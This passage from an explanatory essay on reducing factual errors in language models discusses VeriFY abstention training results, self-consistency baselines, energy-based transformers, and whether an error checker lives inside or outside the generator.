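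| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 15.7% | 8.5% |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 26.1% | 16.1% |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 30.8% | 25.9% |

On TriviaQA, VeriFY with span masking avoided 12 errors and gave only 2.3 fewer correct answers per hundred questions. About 70 per cent of its refusals were on questions the original model hadn't answered correctly. On HotpotQA, it refused much more often, but 46 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong.

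The researchers favour masking because it scores best on a measure that combines the accuracy of a model's answers with how many correct answers it keeps. On TriviaQA, masking gave this model 4.2 more correct answers per hundred questions but also 3.4 more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 1.2, the version without masking scores higher. Span masking produced more correct answers and fewer wrong ones in three of the eight models, but more of both in the other five. So it did not consistently make the models better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and sometimes mainly made them more willing to answer.

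VeriFY's gain over an untrained check also varies by model. Altinisik and colleagues compared it with self-consistency, which samples several answers and abstains if too few agree with the first. On Gemma 2 9B, self-consistency gave 74.0 per cent correct and 11.3 per cent wrong, almost as good as VeriFY, but it needs several extra samples per question. It failed on Qwen2.5-3B, reducing correct answers from 55.5 to 14.8 per cent. The researchers observed that some small models couldn't reliably tell whether two answers agreed. VeriFY kept correct answers at 52.2 per cent, so training can teach a generator to judge agreement where prompting fails.

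They also inserted an unrelated question and answer into the prompt to see whether disrupting the model could replace the training. The disrupted models kept fewer correct answers, and the researchers conclude that models must learn to reason about uncertainty during training. But an unrelated question doesn't test the answer the way VeriFY's questions do, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good written check could work without training.

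Traces of one model's mistakes did not teach an unrelated model when to abstain. Gemma 2 9B refused about 15 per cent of TriviaQA questions after training on its own traces and about 17 per cent after training on traces from the smaller Gemma 2 2B, but only 1.5 per cent after training on traces from Qwen2.5-7B, a model from a different family. Altinisik and colleagues suspect this is because each family represents uncertainty differently.

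### One function that judges and generates

Energy-based models remove even the distinction between writing an answer and scoring it. They contain a function E(c, y) that takes a prompt c and a candidate answer y and returns a number, the energy, which is low if the two fit together. If the model also defines probabilities, they are

p(y | c) = exp(−E(c, y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if "Rome" has an energy of 0 after "Ana lives in", "Oslo" has an energy of 3, and there are no other candidates, "Rome" gets a probability of about 95 per cent. An ordinary language model also fits this definition, with E = −log p, but it calculates the probabilities directly.

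Energy-Based Transformers, which Alexi Gladstone and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead generate by searching for low energy. The model starts with a random prediction and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

y ← y − η · (slope of E at y)

where η sets the size of the step. For text, y is a list of probabilities for the next token. Suppose there are only two cities, y is the probability of "Rome", and the energy is (y − 0.9)². If the model starts at y = 0.5 with η = 0.25, it moves to 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.85, and approaches 0.9. It can take more steps on a hard prediction, or start from several random points and keep the result with the lowest energy.

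Training adjusts the energy function so that this search ends close to the word that comes next in the text. Nobody has to label errors, and the function that scores a prediction also produces it. A designer could therefore build a model that works on its own in the strict sense and still scores each of its predictions.

But the energy measures how well a prediction fits the training text, not whether it is true. If the training text doesn't include where Cleo lives, "Lima" and "Quito" may have the same energy, so further steps can't determine which is right. The training therefore creates the same pressure to guess as standard pretraining.

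Gladstone and colleagues tested how well their models predicted text, but not whether the models stated fewer falsehoods. No published study seems to compare the factual accuracy of such a model with that of an ordinary transformer. The design might help with reasoning errors, where extra computation can expose a conflict, but any benefit for factual questions is only conjecture.

### Moving the discriminator inside

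A system without a separate checker can still use discrimination, either within the generator or during its training. VeriFY ends with a judgement of whether to reply, and reference answers shape that judgement during training. OSCAR's finished model makes no explicit judgement, but its training used both the model's own verdicts and labels for the objects in each image. Abstention rewards similarly use a verifier during training to teach the generator which answers to withhold. Calling these methods purely generative because one network produces all the text would hide where the information about errors came from.

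There is a good case for the opposite view, that a generator always had a discriminator. A language model is generative as a whole, but each step fits the definition of a discriminative model, with the next word as the label. To predict text well, the model also has to distinguish names it has facts about from names it doesn't, and Gemma formed features for this without any labelled errors. On this view, the model samples the refusal in a VeriFY trace one token at a time, like any other text.

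Both descriptions fit the same computation, so choosing between them doesn't affect how often a model is wrong. The information available to the checker matters more. A separate checker can use a register that the generator never had access to, and a developer can replace the checker if it fails. An internal checker takes less compute and can use signals that never reach the output, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge as the generator. It may detect that the model is guessing where Cleo lives, which is enough for the model to abstain, but it can't correct the guess.
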